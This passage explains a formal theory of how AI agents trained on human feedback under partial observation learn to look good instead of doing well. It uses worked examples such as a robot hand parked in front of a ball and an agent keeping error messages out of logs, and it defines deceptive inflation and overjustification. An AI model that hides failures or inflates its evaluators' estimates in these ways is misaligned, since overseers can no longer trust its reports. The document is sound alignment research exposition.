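# How an AI agent's behaviour can mislead or inform a human who sees only part of it

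## Learning rewards from human comparisons

When a person rates an AI agent's work by reading a log file, the agent can earn a better rating by keeping an error message out of the log. The most common way to train an agent on such ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers of language models use widely. If the person sees only part of what happened, training can favour behaviour that looks good over behaviour that is good. It can also lead the agent to waste effort on showing that its work is good. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal theory of these effects. The theory builds on an older result that, if the human sees everything, a learner can work out the best way to act from enough of the human's choices.

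### States, policies and returns

The theory describes the agent's environment as a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of acting in steps. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in that state, such as running a command. After each action the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training an agent means changing its policy. An episode is one run from the start to a fixed last step, and a trajectory is the full sequence of states in an episode.

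A reward function R puts a number on each state according to how much the human values it. The return G of a trajectory s, with states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, is the total:

G(s) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γᵀR(s_T)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards; at γ = 1, rewards at all steps count equally. The true value J of a policy is the average return of its trajectories, weighted by how likely the policy is to produce each one. An optimal policy is one with the highest J.

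An example from Lang and colleagues illustrates these quantities. An agent has to install the drivers for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on such cards. Installing the drivers gives a reward of 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one adds −5. With γ = 1, the trajectory's return is 11 if both installations work, 1 if the agent stops after the drivers, and −4 if CUDA fails. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the policy of trying it has a true value of ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5. Stopping after the drivers has a value of 1, so the agent should try to install CUDA.

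### From comparisons to a policy

All of this presupposes a reward function, which nobody can write down for most tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that a modern neural network could learn one from people's choices instead. Their system ran three processes at once. The agent acted in its environment and adjusted its policy to maximise the reward predicted by a second network, the reward model. The system sent a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of this behaviour, and the person marked one clip as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The system also trained the reward model to fit all the comparisons gathered so far. The raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and in the experiments with real people they worked for a total of 30 minutes to five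 hours.

The reward model makes it practical to train an agent from human comparisons, since reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience and no one could score all of it by hand. But the agent then trains against a prediction of the human's judgement, so it has an incentive to exploit anything the reward model gets wrong about the human's values.

With language models the steps usually run in sequence. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard pipeline, developers first fine-tune a model on answers that people wrote, then fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, and then optimise the language model against that reward model. A penalty in the last step keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model, so that it does not drift off to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Some newer methods,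 such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and fit the policy to the comparisons directly. (The pipeline's literature calls the fine-tuned starting model the "reference policy". In the theory of misleading behaviour the same phrase means something else: the policy against which one compares an agent's behaviour, usually the one with the highest true value.)

### The Boltzmann choice rule

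To get from choices back to values, the learner needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Boltzmann rule, which for two options coincides with a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. A human who compares trajectories s and s′ picks s with probability

P(s over s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns zero into one half. So the modelled human chooses at random between two trajectories of equal return, and chooses the one with the higher return more reliably as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts how often one player beats the other.

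The positive number β sets how strongly choices depend on returns. For example, the human might compare stopping after the drivers (return 1) with the failed CUDA installation (return −4), a difference of 5. At β = 0.2, β times the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the human prefers the better trajectory about 73 times in 100. At β = 1, the figure is above 99 in 100. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the rule as the distribution that assumes the least (the one with maximum entropy) about a person whose choices have an average return within some margin of the best. A wider margin means a lower β. As β grows without limit, the probability that the person picks the option with the higher return approaches 1.

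People do not choose exactly this way. Christiano and colleagues found it helpful to assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%, because people make some errors however large the gap is. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists deeper violations, including annotators who want different things and circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A), which no assignment of returns can reproduce. Lang and colleagues accept that the rule is false in practice but use it as an optimistic assumption, because they expect real feedback to cause problems at least as bad as those that arise with a human who follows the rule.

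### What unlimited comparisons settle

Suppose now that the human sees both trajectories in full and follows the rule exactly, and that the learner can ask about every pair as often as it likes. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed that the learner can then find out almost everything about the return function. They also worked out how much a learner can find out from many other kinds of data.

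The argument is short. With unlimited data, the frequency with which the human picks s over s′ settles on the exact probability P. The sigmoid never gives the same output for two different inputs, so the learner can run it backwards:

G(s) − G(s′) = (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P))

In the example, P = 0.73 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, and dividing that by 0.2 gives the difference in return, 5. The learner can do this for every pair, then take any one trajectory as its zero point and calculate the returns of the others relative to it. It cannot find the actual return of the zero-point trajectory, because adding the same constant to every return doesn't change the differences between them, and so doesn't change the choice probabilities.

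The missing constant does not change how the policies rank, because adding c to the return of every trajectory adds c to the true value of every policy. Complete comparisons therefore determine which policies are optimal. This calculation assumes that the learner knows β. If it does not, it recovers the returns only up to a constant and a positive scale factor, but multiplying all the returns by the same positive factor does not change the ranking either.

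This works because the human makes mistakes. A human who never erred would reveal only the order of the trajectories, which in the CUDA example is that 11 beats 1 and 1 beats −4. The order would be the same if the failed installation had a return of −20, but trying for CUDA at even odds would then have a true value of −4.5, and the agent ought to stop after the drivers. Boltzmann errors distinguish the two cases because their frequency depends on the size of the gap between returns. Skalse and colleagues stress that this relies heavily on the precise form of the noise and would fail for many other kinds. For example, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that pairwise choices cannot determine both the rewards and the noise if the amount of noise varies from one response to another and the learner has to estimate it too.

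Even in the ideal case, comparisons do not fully determine the rewards of individual states. Suppose an episode always passes from state a to state b and then ends. Adding 1 to the reward of a and subtracting 1/γ from the reward of b leaves the return unchanged, since 1 − γ × (1/γ) = 0. No comparison of whole trajectories could detect this change. It does not affect the choice of policy, because a policy's value depends on rewards only through returns.

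The result describes a limit that no real project reaches, because real datasets are finite and have gaps. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that comparisons place items on a common scale only where a chain of comparisons connects them. For example, if annotators compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the data don't determine how a poem compares with a recipe. In principle, a developer could reduce such problems with more comparisons, and could reduce errors from a wrong model of human choice with a better model. But the result also assumes that the human saw both trajectories in full, and when that assumption is false, more comparisons do not fix the problem.

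### What the human sees and what the human believes

The 2017 set-up had no separate symbol for what the human sees. The reward model scored a clip, and the person judged the same clip played as a video. Lang and colleagues separate the two with an observation function, which assigns to each state what the human sees of it. (In the general version, the same state can produce different observations with different probabilities.) Applying the function along a trajectory gives the human's observation of the whole trajectory, such as the finished log file. Problems arise when trajectories differ in what happened but look the same to the human.

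Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early example from 2017, a simulation in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought the hand was holding it.

The belief B describes what such evaluators think happened. For each observation, B assigns every possible trajectory a probability, and these probabilities sum to 1. B might come from Bayesian updating. The human begins with a prior, a set of probabilities over the policies the agent might be following, and knows how the environment works and which states produce which observations. At each step, the human reweights the possibilities by how likely each policy was to lead to each next state and how likely that state was to produce what they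 then saw. Finally, the human sums over the policies to get probabilities for trajectories alone.

How confident an evaluator should be that the robot hand grasped the ball depends heavily on the evaluator's prior. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evaluator thinks the policy is 90% likely to try to grasp the ball and 10% likely to just park the hand between the ball and the camera. An attempted grasp works half the time and otherwise knocks the ball visibly away. The video shows a hand over a ball that stays put. A successful grasp has a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and a parked hand has a weight of 0.10, so the evaluator should be about 82% sure of a grasp. An evaluator who started with even odds between the two policies should be only about 33% sure after watching the same video.

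The theory does not require the human to be this careful. B can be any rule that turns observations into probabilities, including that of a person who reads every silent log as a success. Jeon and colleagues had already allowed for people who choose between things that are not trajectories, such as spoken instructions, by linking each option to a distribution over trajectories. B links a log or a video to such a distribution in the same way. This is not a realistic model of human thought, since nobody holds probabilities for every possible course of events in a computer system. Lang and Forré think it more realistic that people judge a few broad features of what happened. They also point out that people can see everything and still form a wrong belief. For example, a person can read every line of an attempted proof and still lack the competence to tell whether it is right.

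B concerns what happened, and therefore how well the agent did, but people can also be wrong about what the agent sees. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) describes people who assumed that a robot had a human's field of view, and so wanted explanations they would not have needed if they had known what it could see. Lang and colleagues set this problem aside by letting the agent see the full state, so that only the human's view is partial. By contrast, in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) the agent gets only noisy observations of a hidden state, and in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) the human and the AI assistant get separate observations.

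When the agent sees everything but the human sees only part, inverting the sigmoid still turns the human's choice frequencies into exact differences between numbers. A learner that assumes the human saw everything will treat those numbers as the returns of the trajectories. But the human was choosing between two logs, based on a belief about the trajectories that produced them. This leaves open what the numbers measure and how an agent trained to maximise them will behave.

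## What the agent is trained to maximise when the human sees only part

A naive learner is a reward-learning system that treats the human's feedback as if the human had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it learns how good each trajectory looks to the human, which can differ from how good the trajectory is. Lang and colleagues prove this by following each step from what happens in an episode to what the human chooses.

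### From trajectory to choice

In each episode, the agent produces a trajectory s, and the observation function turns s into an observation O(s), such as a log or a video. In this model, the observation depends only on the environment's states, so the agent can change what the human sees only by changing those states. Lang and colleagues leave out agents that report their own results, such as an AI asset manager that tells its client that a shrinking portfolio is growing.

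The human's belief then gives each possible trajectory s′ a probability B(s′ | O(s)). To judge the observation, the human averages the returns of these trajectories, weighted by the belief. The result is the apparent return:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all possible trajectories s′

The G on the right is the true return function, so the human in this model applies their real values. G_obs differs from G only because the human is unsure or wrong about what happened.

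In the earlier example of the simulated robot hand, an attempted grasp works half the time and otherwise knocks the ball visibly away, and a hand parked in front of the ball looks just like a successful grasp. If a successful grasp has a return of 1 and everything else has a return of 0, an evaluator who sees the hand over the ball and is 82% sure of a grasp expects a return of 0.82. This is the apparent return of both the successful grasp and the parked hand, so it underestimates the grasp by 0.18 and overestimates the parked hand by 0.82. If the ball rolls away, the evaluator can see the failure, so the apparent return is correctly 0.

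Finally, the human chooses. Lang and colleagues keep the Boltzmann rule but apply it to apparent returns:

P(s over s′) = σ(β(G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′)))

The evaluator chooses at random between a grasp and a parked hand. If the human sees everything and believes what they see, G_obs equals G and the formula becomes the ordinary Boltzmann rule.

### What the naive learner infers

The naive learner has the trajectories and the human's choices. It assumes that some return function G̃ explains the choices through the ordinary rule, P = σ(β(G̃(s) − G̃(s′))). With unlimited comparisons it knows P exactly, so it can invert the sigmoid:

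G̃(s) − G̃(s′) = (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P)) = G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′)

The learner calculates the middle expression, which equals the difference in apparent returns because apparent returns determined the human's choices. The learner therefore recovers G_obs up to a constant.

The next stage of training searches for the policy whose trajectories have the highest average learned return. Apart from the constant, this average is the apparent value J_obs(π), the average of G_obs(s) over the trajectories that policy π produces. Lang and colleagues prove (Proposition 4.1) that if observations are deterministic, a naive learner with unlimited comparisons selects a policy that maximises J_obs. More comparisons make the learner's estimate of G_obs more precise but don't bring that estimate closer to G.

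For the robot hand, J and J_obs disagree about which policy is better:

| Policy | True value J | J_obs if the evaluator is 82% sure of a grasp | J_obs if the evaluator is 33% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to grasp the ball | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Park the hand in front of it | 0 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

Parking produces the ambiguous video every time, while trying to grasp produces it only half the time, so parking has twice the apparent value. A more suspicious evaluator lowers both values in the same proportion, so parking still ranks higher unless the evaluator is certain that the video never shows a grasp, in which case both policies have an apparent value of zero.

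J_obs can also be written in a form that is easier to compare with J. Take the human's belief after each episode and average it over all the episodes that the policy might produce. This gives an average belief B_π(s), the probability that the human assigns on average to trajectory s when judging policy π. If P_π(s) is the probability that the policy really produces s, then

J(π) = Σ P_π(s) × G(s)

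J_obs(π) = Σ B_π(s) × G(s)

J and J_obs use the same values G, but J weights each trajectory by how often it happens, while J_obs weights it by how strongly the human believes it happened. An agent can raise J_obs by doing well where the human can see it, or by doing something else that the human mistakes for success.

The proof assumes that the learner can give each trajectory any score. Many reward models score individual states and add up the scores, and G_obs cannot always be written as such a sum. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs Python and may then try to install NumPy, a Python package for numerical computing. NumPy cannot install without Python, and a successful NumPy installation leaves no message in the log. An error message about NumPy lowers the apparent return more if Python is already installed, because NumPy could then have installed silently, and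 the message rules that out. A reward model that gives the failed state one fixed score cannot capture both cases. Lang and colleagues set this difficulty aside in the proof, but their own experiments used a reward model that adds up state scores. The resulting policies matched the predictions from J_obs in all but four of the settings they tried.

### Noisy observations

Observations are deterministic if the same trajectory always produces the same observation. They can still be ambiguous, like the video of the parked hand. Determinism matters for the proof because each pair of trajectories then produces only one pair of observations. A single sigmoid therefore describes the human's choice, and the learner can invert it.

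Observations are noisy if the same trajectory can look different on different occasions, for instance because a rater opens a random sample of the files that an agent changed. G_obs is then an average over the possible observations. How often the human picks one trajectory over another is an average of sigmoids. As Lang and colleagues note, the learner cannot recover the average difference in apparent return from the log-odds of that frequency, because the sigmoid is curved.

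In an invented example with β = 1, the naive learner ranks two trajectories, s and t, in the opposite order to their G_obs. Trajectory s looks like a return of 4 half the time and 0 the other half, so its G_obs is 2. Trajectory t always looks like 1.5, and trajectory u always looks like 0. The human picks s over u 98% of the time when s looks good and 50% of the time when it looks bad, or about 74% overall. From this, the naive learner calculates ln(0.74 / 0.26) and places s only about 1.05 above u. It places t 1.5 above u, so it infers that t is better than s. But when the human compares s with t directly, they pick s about 55% of the time. No single return function can reproduce all three frequencies under the ordinary Boltzmann rule, so what the learner infers depends on which comparisons it has.

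The distortion is small if the differences in apparent return are small compared with 1/β, because the sigmoid is nearly linear around zero. The learner then still recovers roughly G_obs. But this kind of noise does not let a naive learner recover the true returns, because the human's choices still depend on apparent returns.

### Direct preference optimisation

Lang and colleagues give ChatGPT as their example of partial observation in a deployed product. Users can rate an answer without having seen the web pages the model read to write it, and OpenAI's privacy policy, as Lang and colleagues describe it, allows the company to train models on these ratings.

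Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same problem, although it uses no separate reward model. Instead, an answer's implicit reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the language model's current probability of giving that answer and its probability before this stage of training. Training adjusts the model's probabilities until differences in implicit reward predict the human's choices through the Boltzmann rule. If the human judged the answers on partial observations, the differences that predict those choices are differences in G_obs.

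Lang and colleagues base this conclusion on a 2023 theorem by Hejna and Sadigh about inverse preference learning, a method that includes DPO as a special case. Under that theorem, the method converges to a policy that maximises the implicit reward function that best matches the human's judgements, whether or not those judgements are correct.

DPO and the standard pipeline both discourage the model from moving far from its starting point, and Proposition 4.1 leaves this out. This restriction limits how far training can push the model towards answers that only look good. But it adds no information about what the human missed, so among the policies near the starting point, training still favours those with a high apparent value.

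### A human who knows the policy

In one special case, the apparent value J_obs equals the true value J for every policy, however little the human sees. This holds when the human knows the exact policy they are judging, knows how the environment works and which observations it produces, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule (Lang et al., Proposition D.1).

The proof uses a general fact about Bayesian beliefs. If someone starts with the correct probabilities, their beliefs after an observation, averaged over all the observations they might make, equal their starting beliefs. A human who knows the policy starts with P_π, the probabilities with which the policy produces each trajectory. The average belief B_π therefore equals P_π, so the formulas for J and J_obs are the same. This argument also works for noisy observations.

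The human can still misjudge individual episodes. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to park its hand or try for the ball, and the evaluator knows this. The robot then parks its hand in half of the episodes, grasps the ball in a quarter and knocks it away in a quarter. An evaluator who sees the hand over the ball should assign a probability of 1/3 to a grasp. This overestimates the value of each episode with a parked hand by 1/3 and underestimates each successful grasp by 2/3, but parked hands are twice as common as grasps, so the errors cancel. The true value and the apparent value are both 0.25. Lang and colleagues point out that this human could give correct feedback without observing anything, by working out the policy's expected return.

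They call these conditions unrealistic, and none of their other results depend on them. Nobody can fully predict how a large neural network will act in every state. Even an evaluator who could do so would have a problem, because training changes the policy. Suppose the evaluator knows, correctly, that the robot always tries to grasp the ball. When the evaluator sees a hand over the ball, they can be certain of a grasp, so the apparent return is 1 and the policy's apparent value of 0.5 is correct. A naive learner fits a reward model to this evaluator's choices and so gives the video of a hand over the ball the top score. When the robot then trains against that reward model, it can earn the top score every time by just keeping its hand over the ball. To keep J_obs equal to J, the evaluator would have to know about each change of policy, and the learner would have to stop relying on comparisons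 from before the change.

### Other ways for the human to choose

Proposition 4.1 also relies on the Boltzmann rule, which real people do not follow. Lang and colleagues cite, among other evidence, research on the planning fallacy (people's tendency to underestimate how long their tasks will take) and on people who respond to risk as well as to averages. They regard the rule as an optimistic assumption about human feedback.

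In Lang and colleagues' Example D.4, no way of choosing would let the human compensate for what they cannot see, whether they follow the Boltzmann rule or do something else, such as marking down anything suspicious. The agent takes one of three actions, a, b or c. Action a always leads to outcome a, and action b always leads to outcome b. Action c usually leads to outcome c, but with a small probability ε it leads to outcome a. Outcome c is the best, and a and b are equally bad, so the agent should choose action c. The human can recognise outcome a but cannot tell b from c. The example's only assumption about how the human chooses is that the probability of picking one observation over another and the probability of the opposite choice add up to 1.

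Since outcomes b and c look the same, the human's choices cannot separate them, and the naive learner gives both the same score, x. It gives outcome a some score y. The three actions then have these learned values:

- action a: y
- action b: x
- action c: (1 − ε)x + εy

The learned value of action c is a mixture of the values of the other two actions, so it can never be higher than both. The agent learns to take action b if x is greater than y, and action a if y is greater than x. If x and y are equal, all three actions tie. So training never makes the agent prefer c, the best action, whatever rule the human follows.

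The example needs the chance of failure ε. If action c always worked, it would tie with action b, and an agent that preferred both to a might happen to choose the right one. Any risk of a visible failure, however small, breaks the tie in favour of b whenever x is greater than y. The robot hand example has the same structure if the hand can also knock the ball away on purpose. Knocking the ball away is action a, parking is b, trying to grasp is c, and ε is one half.

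Example D.4 supports the claim that the Boltzmann rule is optimistic, but doesn't establish it for every task. Suppose the robot can only park its hand or try to grasp the ball. An evaluator who perversely preferred videos of the ball rolling away would lead the naive learner to the right policy, because the robot knocks the ball away only when it tries to grasp it. This evaluator does better than a Boltzmann-rational one, but only by rewarding visible failure, and would lose that advantage if the robot could knock the ball away on purpose. We can therefore reasonably expect the rule to be optimistic about real people, and Example D.4 shows that in some tasks no other rule would help.

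Part of the result doesn't depend on the Boltzmann rule. If the human's choices depend only on what they observe, two trajectories that look the same have the same chance of being preferred to any alternative. A learner with unlimited comparisons and no other information has to score them equally, even if one is a success and the other a failure. The Boltzmann rule determines the exact score. An evaluator who judged each video by its worst plausible explanation would score the hand over the ball below 0.82, but the grasp and the parked hand would still get the same score.

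The same is true of people who judge features instead of whole trajectories. In the model that Lang and Forré propose, the human estimates how strongly each feature is present, such as whether the ball is in the hand, and adds up the features' values, weighted by those estimates. The judgement depends only on the observation, so a naive learner would again learn how good things look. To avoid this, either the human would have to see more or the learner would have to model what the human believes.

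## Measuring misleading and informing behaviour

The apparent value J_obs is a single number, so it does not show whether an agent did better work, got the human to overrate poor work, or got the human to stop underrating good work. To tell these cases apart, Lang and colleagues compare the human's estimate of each trajectory's value with its true value, and measure overestimates and underestimates separately.

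### Overestimation and underestimation error

For a trajectory s, the overestimation error E+ and the underestimation error E- are

E+(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E-(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

At most one of E+ and E- can be above zero for any trajectory, and both are zero if the human's estimate is exactly right. If an evaluator is 82% sure that the robot hand has made a grasp, E+ is 0.82 when the hand is only parked, and E- is 0.18 when the grasp is successful.

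A policy's average errors weight each trajectory by how often the policy produces it:

E+(π) = Σ P_π(s) × E+(s)

E-(π) = Σ P_π(s) × E-(s)

Half of the attempted grasps work and the rest fail visibly, so the policy of trying has an average underestimation error of ½ × 0.18 = 0.09.

| Policy | True value J | Apparent value J_obs | Average E+ | Average E- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to grasp the ball | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.09 |
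| Park the hand in front of it | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |

These errors concern only the return, which a human can estimate correctly while being wrong about what happened. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent can install CUDA with or without a setting that suppresses error messages. If the installation succeeds, both the log and the return of 11 are the same either way. The human may be wrong about which command the agent ran, but both errors are zero.

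Conversely, a careful evaluator who gives a grasp exactly the probability that the evidence supports still has an underestimation error whenever the grasp was real. So E+ and E- reflect reasonable uncertainty as well as bad reasoning.

If observations are noisy, the measures leave out some mistakes. Suppose a trajectory with a return of 2 looks like it has a return of 4 half the time and 0 the other half. The human is wrong by 2 every time, but G_obs averages out to 2, so the trajectory has no measured error of either kind.

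The naive learner cannot calculate E+ or E- because it only has information about how good a trajectory looked. Measuring them for a real agent requires another way to find out how good the trajectory actually was, such as a slower check with access to everything the human missed.

### The gap between apparent and true value

Lang and colleagues call the difference G_obs(s) − G(s) the misleadingness of a trajectory, M(s). It is positive if the trajectory looks better than it is and negative if it looks worse. If M(s) is positive, then E+(s) = M(s) and E-(s) = 0. If M(s) is negative, then E+(s) = 0 and E-(s) = −M(s). In both cases, and also when M(s) is zero,

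E+(s) − E-(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s)

Averaging both sides over the trajectories that a policy produces gives

E+(π) − E-(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The identity holds for both robot policies. For trying to grasp, 0 − 0.09 equals 0.41 − 0.50, and for parking, both sides are 0.82 − 0. It follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds whatever the human believes and however they choose.

The right-hand side is a signed average, so an overestimate in one episode can cancel an underestimate in another. This happens with the robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to park its hand, when the evaluator knows about the coin. The evaluator overrates half of the episodes by 1/3 and underrates another quarter by 2/3, so E+ and E- both average 1/6. The signed gap is zero, although the evaluator misjudges three quarters of the episodes. Adding the two averages instead of subtracting them gives the evaluator's average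 absolute error, 1/3.

The signed gap is enough for some purposes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, use only J_obs − J, which they call the evaluation error. They train a monitor to look for deception in the full record of a language-model agent's work, and they need penalties large enough to cancel whatever the agent gains from the evaluator's partial view. The signed gap suits this purpose because that gain is a net amount. But it is a poor measure of how well informed the human is, and it does not show whether a policy gained by adding overestimates or by removing underestimates.

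### Four ways to change the human's errors

To decide whether a policy misleads or informs, Lang and colleagues compare its average errors with those of a reference policy, for which they use the policy with the highest true value. Each of the two errors can rise or fall, and they name the four possibilities:

| Change from the reference policy | Name | What happens to the human's estimates | Kind of behaviour |
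|---|---|---|---|
| E+ rises | Inflating | They become too optimistic | Misleading |
| E+ falls | Disillusioning | Mistaken optimism shrinks | Informing |
| E- rises | Downplaying | They become too pessimistic | Misleading |
| E- falls | Justifying | Mistaken pessimism shrinks | Informing |

Rearranging the identity shows which of these a naive learner rewards:

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E+(π) − E-(π)

At a given true value, inflating and justifying raise the apparent value, while disillusioning and downplaying lower it. Training therefore encourages an agent to correct the human's mistakes only when the correction makes its work look better, and discourages it from revealing failures the human had missed. Inflating and justifying, which training rewards, have undesirable forms called deceptive inflation and overjustification, whose definitions add a condition on apparent or true value.

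A single policy can mislead on one measure and inform on the other. Lang and colleagues simulated the NumPy task, in which a successful installation is silent. An attempt works half the time and adds 5 to the return when it does. When the simulated human sees no message about NumPy, it is 90% sure that NumPy is installed. The best policy is to attempt the installation. The human then underrates each silent success by 0.5 (a tenth of 5), so the average underestimation error, E-, is 0.25. The naive learner instead learned to stop after Python. The log then looks the same as after a silent success, so the human overrates every episode by 4.5 (nine tenths of 5). Compared with attempting the installation, stopping both inflates, by raising the average overestimation error, E+, from 0 to 4.5, and justifies, by lowering the average E- from 0.25 to 0.

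However, this agent has not informed anyone in the ordinary sense of the word. The underestimation error fell because the agent no longer produces the successes that the human would have doubted. An average error can change because the human judges the same events differently or because the events become more or less common. The four names do not distinguish between these two causes.

When the human either accepts or rejects each answer, average E+ can rank policies differently from the more familiar false positive rate. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the human is always certain, average E+ is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the human accepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference policy gives 10 wrong answers in 100 and the human accepts 8 of them. Its average E+ is 0.08 and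 its false positive rate is 80%. Another policy gives 40 wrong answers in 100, and the human accepts 10 of them. Its average E+ is 0.10, so it counts as inflating, but its false positive rate is only 25%. The human catches a much larger share of the second policy's mistakes but still accepts more of them, because it makes more.

### What the comparison leaves out

Lang and colleagues measure errors about returns, and measure them against the best policy, which settles some awkward cases. Scott Emmons, one of Lang's co-authors, described one in episode 33 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research. A robot stands still when it could have been reading the phone book aloud. Its owner knows less than they might have, but it would be odd to say that the robot had misled them. On Lang and colleagues' measures, the robot's silence about the phone book does not mislead the owner, because not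 knowing phone numbers does not affect their estimate of the return. Lang and colleagues also compare the robot with a policy that does the task as well as possible, not with the most instructive policy imaginable.

That best policy may itself leave the human with false impressions, so the reference provides a baseline for the human's error as well as showing what would otherwise have happened. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, pointed out that an agent can therefore cause false beliefs without counting as deceptive, as long as it does so less than the best policy would.

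The definitions don't refer to what the agent knows or wants. Emmons gave the example of a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of someone who oddly concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. The overestimation error is large even if the robot only wanted to open the door. Emmons said that he and his colleagues deliberately left out the agent's reasoning so that the definition would cover an agent that learns by trial and error which actions earn good ratings, without knowing why they work. He thinks the definition best matches ordinary intuitions about deception when such training produced the policy. If opening the door regularly earned the robot better ratings, training would make it open the door more often. If a policy wasn't trained on the human's ratings, a high overestimation error may reflect only the human's poor judgement.

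### When the best policy looks too good and a bad one looks too poor

The human can overrate the best available policy and underrate a worse one. Lang and colleagues show this with four small cases (their Example D.7). An agent chooses between actions a, b, c and d, each of which normally leads to the outcome with the same letter. The human cannot tell outcome a from b, or c from d, and gives each outcome in a pair a probability of one half. In each case, one action sometimes leads to a different outcome. Lang and colleagues specify only the order of the returns and which gaps between them are large, so the numbers here are one choice that fits.

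In case (a), the four outcomes have returns of 10, −100, 4 and 2, and action d slips to outcome b 1% of the time. Outcomes a and b both look like (10 − 100)/2 = −45. Outcomes c and d both look like (4 + 2)/2 = 3. The actions then compare as follows:

| Action in case (a) | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | −45 |
| b | −100 | −45 |
| c | 4 | 3 |
| d | 0.98 | 2.52 |

A naive learner selects action c, which the human underrates by 1. Action a is worth 6 more than c, but the learner cannot find it through training because its outcome looks the same as the disastrous outcome b.

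Case (b) is the same except that outcome d has a return of 12. Outcomes c and d now look like (4 + 12)/2 = 8. Action d has an apparent value of only 7.47, because of the small risk of slipping to b, so the learner again selects c. This time the human overrates c by 4. The best choice is action d, with a true value of 10.88. (If d slipped more often than once in 56 attempts, action a would be best instead.)

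In cases (c) and (d), outcomes a, b, c and d have returns of 10, 8, 2 and 0. The human values outcomes a and b at 9 each, and outcomes c and d at 1 each. In case (c), half the time action a leads to outcome d instead, so its true and apparent values both fall to 5. The learner selects action b, which is the best action with a true value of 8, although the human overrates it by 1. In case (d), action b leads to outcome d half the time instead. The learner selects action a, which is the best action in this case, although the human underrates it by 1.

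| Case | Selected action | Apparent value | True value | Misleadingness M | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | c | 3 | 4 | −1 | a |
| (b) | c | 8 | 4 | +4 | d |
| (c) | b | 9 | 8 | +1 | b |
| (d) | a | 9 | 10 | −1 | a |

Case (c) also shows why a trajectory's misleadingness differs from misleading behaviour. The selected action has a positive M, meaning the human is too optimistic about it. But the action is also the reference policy, so it cannot raise the human's error above the reference level. No policy with a higher true value would have left the human better informed.

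Cases (a) and (b) differ only in the return of outcome d, which action c never leads to. Changing that return turns an underestimate of c into an overestimate, but the learner selects c for the same reason in both cases: it is the surest way to produce the better-looking observation. Lang and colleagues conclude that misleadingness does not by itself contribute to what training optimises. If training favoured overestimation itself, the learner would select action b, which the human overrates by 55 in both cases, far more than any other action. But b has a true value of −100, so its apparent value is still only −45. A naive learner favours an overestimated action only when the overestimate is large enough to make up for the loss of true value.

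Knowing whether the human overrates a policy is not enough to tell whether the policy is the best. It is more informative to compare how much the human overrates it with how much they overrate the best policy. Li and colleagues restate a result from Lang and colleagues' theory about the signed gap J_obs − J, which is a policy's apparent value minus its true value. If a policy with the highest apparent value is not one of the best, its gap must exceed the best policy's gap by at least the difference in their true values, because its apparent value is at least as high as the best policy's.

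In case (a), the gap is −1 for the selected action and −55 for the best one. The difference of 54 is well above the 6 points of true value lost, and it comes entirely from a smaller underestimation error, since the human overrates neither action. In case (b), the gap is +4 for the selected action and −3.41 for the best one, so the difference is 7.41, while the loss is 6.88. Both errors contribute to this difference, as the average E+ rises from 0.55 to 4 and the average E- falls from 3.96 to 0.

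## Two failures defined against a reference policy

Lang and colleagues define two failures, deceptive inflation and overjustification, by adding a condition on value to each of the two changes that training rewards, inflating and justifying. The conditions are needed because neither change is a failure in itself. An agent can cause a few more overestimates while its overall rating falls, and a human may be glad to learn that the agent did better than they thought. Lang and colleagues also prove that if a naive learner settles on a policy worse than the best one, that policy shows at least one of the two failures, except in some ties.

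### What each condition contributes

A policy π shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy π_ref if

E+(π) > E+(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref)

It shows overjustification relative to π_ref if

E-(π) < E-(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref)

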